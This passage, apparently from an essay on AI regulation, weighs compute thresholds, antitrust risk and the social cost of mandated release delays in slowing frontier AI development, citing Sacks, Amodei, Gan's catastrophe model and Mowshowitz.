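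Within a country, common rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. David Sacks objects to a model bill that he says Anthropic has circulated in Congress. 凤凰网 quotes him as saying it covers any model trained with at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, while today's frontier models use about 10^27. The count includes later training, so a start-up that adapts a large downloadable model might need audits and embedded evaluators. Amodei says he supports rules that fall only or disproportionately on frontier companies. A higher threshold, such as the 10^26 that Sacks says California and New York use, would address much of this objection.

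Some fixed costs would remain, and large companies could bear them most easily. In Gan's model, losing one of three laboratories would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 percent, so a rule that drove out a competitor could seem to improve safety. But the model leaves out higher prices and the power of the remaining companies. OpenAI itself credits competition with giving people choice and helping prevent a concentration of power.

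Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors that agree to slow down may restrict what customers can buy. Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's warning that even the accord's regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Under US Department of Justice guidance, qualifying joint research and standards work gets a "rule of reason" review, which weighs an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. Gan argues that pacing and safety standards differ from agreements on prices or output, but he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. A limit set by law would probably carry less antitrust risk than one the companies negotiate.

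Delay has a cost even when everyone complies. Suppose a law sets the minimum release time in the linear example at 62.4. If each failure costs outsiders 120, the law saves society about 201 compared with release at 38.7. If failures harm only the developer, the law costs society about 103, mostly through lost use and sales. A single minimum for all programs is therefore worthwhile only if at least about a third of them are the kind whose failures harm outsiders.

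Supporters of pacing don't necessarily want a long delay. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz reports that Dean Ball, who signed an open letter calling for pacing, envisions a temporary slowdown that would still allow progress much faster than today's. A short delay could achieve part of the benefit. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by at most a year lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent, about two-fifths of the reduction from the unrestricted rule, which adds more than four years.

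Thresholds based on danger could also avoid delaying harmless models, but only if evaluators can identify the dangerous ones before release.
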